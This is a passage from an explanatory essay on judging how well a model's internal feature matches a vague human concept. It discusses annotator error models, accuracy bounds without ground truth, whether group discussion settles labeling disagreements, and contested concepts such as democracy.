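| 0.7 | 60% | 100% |

The model treats the annotator in the middle as infallible and assigns every scene to "yes" or "no" with complete certainty. Its perfect fit isn't evidence that these classes exist, because with three annotators the model has seven unknowns (how common true yeses are and two error rates per person) and the labels supply only seven independent frequencies.

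The same thing happens with the auditor's 1,000 scenes. If three interchangeable annotators label each scene, the best-fitting model is the two-group population described earlier, with 319 true yeses and 681 true noes. Under this model, a scene with two yes votes out of three has a 98% chance of being a true yes. About 73 scenes get such a vote, and all are borderline.

More annotators per scene would help expose the problem, because the two classes would fit the labels badly. Later versions of the model, which Chew and colleagues describe, also estimate how difficult each item is, so they can allow for more errors on hesitating pedestrians than on clear cases. But they still assume that each scene has one right answer.

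### Bounds on accuracy against an unknown truth

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) ask whether people's imperfect labels are enough to show that a system matches the truth more often than the average annotator does. Without trying to work out the true labels, they combine an upper bound on people's accuracy with a lower bound on the system's.

For the upper bound, they assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. This is plausible because some items are easy for everybody. Two annotators who are both right also agree, so

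$$A_{ij} \;\ge\; P(\text{both right}) \;\ge\; a_i a_j$$

Averaging over all pairs shows that average agreement is at least the square of average accuracy:

$$\text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{average agreement}}$$

Annotators agree on 91% of the 1,000 scenes, so their average accuracy against any hidden truth is at most $\sqrt{0.91}$, or 95.4%. This limit doesn't apply to a latent, which could in principle match the hidden truth on every scene.

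The lower bound compares the system with a reference label, such as the majority vote. Xu and colleagues assume that when the reference is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, this means that the system is right at least half the time when the reference is wrong. There are then two cases to consider:

- If the reference is right, the system matches it exactly when the system is right too.
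- If the reference is wrong, the system is no more likely to repeat the mistake than to be right.

The system's accuracy against the truth is therefore at least as high as its agreement with the reference. If that agreement exceeds the upper bound for people, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten annotators labeled each of 100 images by the most common color among 20 to 40 objects, and another 100 by the most common shape. Average accuracy for color was 83.6% overall and 85.0% when another annotator was right. For shape, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. When the majority vote on shape was wrong, a weaker network was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. Both networks were always right when the majority was wrong about color.

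This is a favorable test because the researchers trained the networks on generated images with known contents, so the networks could not learn people's labeling mistakes. Many real classifiers are trained on human labels, which can contain such mistakes.

The bounds were then applied to a well-known collection of sentence pairs. Five people had labeled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The bound on people's accuracy was 87.9%. Two language models, from 2018 and 2020, matched the combined labels 89.9% and 91.9% of the time, giving confidence scores of about 93% and 99.99% that they beat the average annotator. These scores account for the limited number of sentence pairs but not for the chance that an assumption is false. The assumption that each pair has a single true answer is doubtful here, because careful people can disagree on this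 kind of task.

For a vague concept, the lower bound can fail badly. The most accurate latent on the 1,000 scenes fires wherever most people would say yes. It matches the majority of an 11-person panel 96.8% of the time, above the 95.4% limit for people, so it would pass the test if we ignore sampling error. Now suppose the true boundary is the cautious one, which counts every scene where anyone would say yes.

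| | Bound | Actual accuracy under the cautious boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | at most 95.4% | 91% |
| Latent | at least 96.8% | 90% |

The latent is in fact slightly worse than the average annotator. The bound fails because the latent and the majority make the same mistakes. When the panel's majority is wrong, the latent is right only about 9% of the time, whereas the assumption requires it to be right half the time.

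Xu and colleagues warn that the assumptions can fail, for example if annotators collude, and recommend collecting a few true labels to check them. The assumptions also fail without collusion if annotators share a boundary that differs from the true one.

### How much disagreement does discussion remove?

If the ideal is what people would say after discussion, an auditor can try to approach it by having annotators discuss the scenes. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements discussion settles. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In the first, workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, using 40 reviews that had split earlier annotators three to two. In the second, which had official guidelines, they judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

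Workers first labeled the texts alone. Those who disagreed then met in groups of three, each with one dissenter, and explained their answers over two rounds of text chat. Finally, each worker privately chose yes, no or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose yes or everyone chose no. After some workers dropped out, 308 groups of two or three remained.

Discussion did more than move people toward the majority's answer. Of 136 groups that began split two against one, about half settled on the majority's answer, while the rest stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's. On sentences with known answers, workers' F1 improved after discussion, but not after they reconsidered alone or saw how others had voted. Part of this improvement may come from excluding answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable".

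The reasons workers gave for a disagreement were related to whether they resolved it. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a resolution were about 77% lower if everyone in the group blamed a fuzzy definition than if nobody did. The odds were also about 77% lower for contradictory evidence and 88% lower for a subjective case. Groups that resolved a case were more likely to get it right if they blamed missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed expertise.

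This fits the idea that discussion can supply an overlooked detail but can't remove vagueness. The evidence is indirect, however, because workers gave these reasons after the discussion. Failing to agree may have led a group to blame the definition. The sarcasm cases were also no harder to resolve than the others, even though there were no official guidelines and some workers complained that nobody had told them what counts as sarcasm.

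Agreement within a group doesn't show that its answer is correct. Schaekermann and colleagues promised a bonus for each case on which a whole group chose the correct answer, which gave workers a reason to agree. Groups were also more likely to agree if one member wrote much more than another.

An auditor can check for this by giving the same scenes to two separate panels. Suppose each panel has three people and always reaches unanimity because the dissenter gives in. On scenes where 70% of people would initially say yes, a panel says yes 78% of the time, so two panels give different verdicts on 34% of these scenes. On scenes where 40% would initially say yes, they differ on 46%. Each panel's unanimity makes it look perfectly reliable, but its verdict depends largely on who was on it. If discussion uncovered a fact that everyone could recognize, the two panels should agree much more often.

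Panels of experts need the same check. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues note in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* that low agreement is typical in expert fields that rely partly on subjective criteria. In the medical recordings they study, an expert's reading of one case can also affect other labels in the sequence. Two panels could therefore reach different verdicts only because they saw the same cases in a different order.

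### Concepts that people keep disputing

Discussion may never produce a single ideal if people disagree about what the concept is for. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", whose proper use remains in dispute. Adcock and Collier give democracy as an example and contrast it with "triangle", which practically everyone understands the same way.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and left out the policies a government produces. His critics want the definition to include social and economic outcomes. Both sides could agree on every fact about a country with free elections and extreme poverty and still disagree about how democratic it is. Neither more information nor a sharper boundary would settle the dispute, because it is about which features matter.

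A latent that tracks free elections would score well against Schumpeter's definition of democracy and poorly against his critics'. The average of the two scores would measure its match with a concept that neither side holds. An auditor should report a score for each definition and argue separately for the one that suits her purpose. Adcock and Collier add that such arguments should be based on the goals of the research, not on what the word "really" means. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether democracy reduces inequality has to leave equality out of the definition of democracy.

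"About to cross" is vague but probably not contested in this way, since few people have a stake in how others use it. "Harm" and "fairness" are more likely to be contested. For these, "the idealized concept" may not refer to anything until someone says whose ideal it is.

### Can a hidden target excuse any score?

Suppose a latent matches annotators on only 60% of scenes, and its defender says that it tracks the true concept and the annotators are wrong about the other 40%. This claim is worth taking seriously only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. Without that requirement, anyone could defend any latent, even one that fires at random, by declaring its outputs to be the ideal labels.

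One prediction is that annotators with better information should agree with the latent more often. The auditor can collect the scenes on which the latent and the original labels disagree, then show new annotators a longer clip or a second camera angle. But some of the original labels were only the less common answer. When the best latent for accuracy disagrees with single labels on the 1,000 scenes, new annotators who see the same footage will side with the latent 64% of the time. The rate with better footage therefore has to be clearly above 64%, not just above 50%, so she needs a comparison group that sees only the original clips.

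It is weaker evidence if the latent predicts the labels of new annotators who have no better information than the original ones. This rules out that the latent has merely picked up the original annotators' habits, but not that it has picked up a mistake everyone makes. Verdicts from separate panels are better evidence if discussion helps people notice something they had missed, provided that the panels don't know the latent's value.

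Controlled edits, like those Klotz and colleagues made to pictures of birds, can also test a latent without true labels. Moving the hesitating pedestrian from the two clips half a step toward the road shouldn't lower a latent for "about to cross". Removing the painted stripes from the road should change that latent much less than one for "near painted stripes". The auditor still needs a definition to know which changes should matter, and the edits test the direction of the latent's response but don't show where its boundary should be.

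The evidence is most direct when the definition refers to something that can be observed later. Under the definition "will step into the road within two seconds if no vehicle is coming", clips from empty roads have true labels, because the next two seconds of video show what the pedestrian did. The auditor can use these clips to score both the latent and the annotators. She can also test the assumption behind Xu and colleagues' lower bound by checking whether the latent is right at least half the time when most annotators are wrong. Clips with approaching cars are harder to label, because a pedestrian who stays on the kerb may have been waiting for the car to pass. Results from empty roads may not carry over to these clips.
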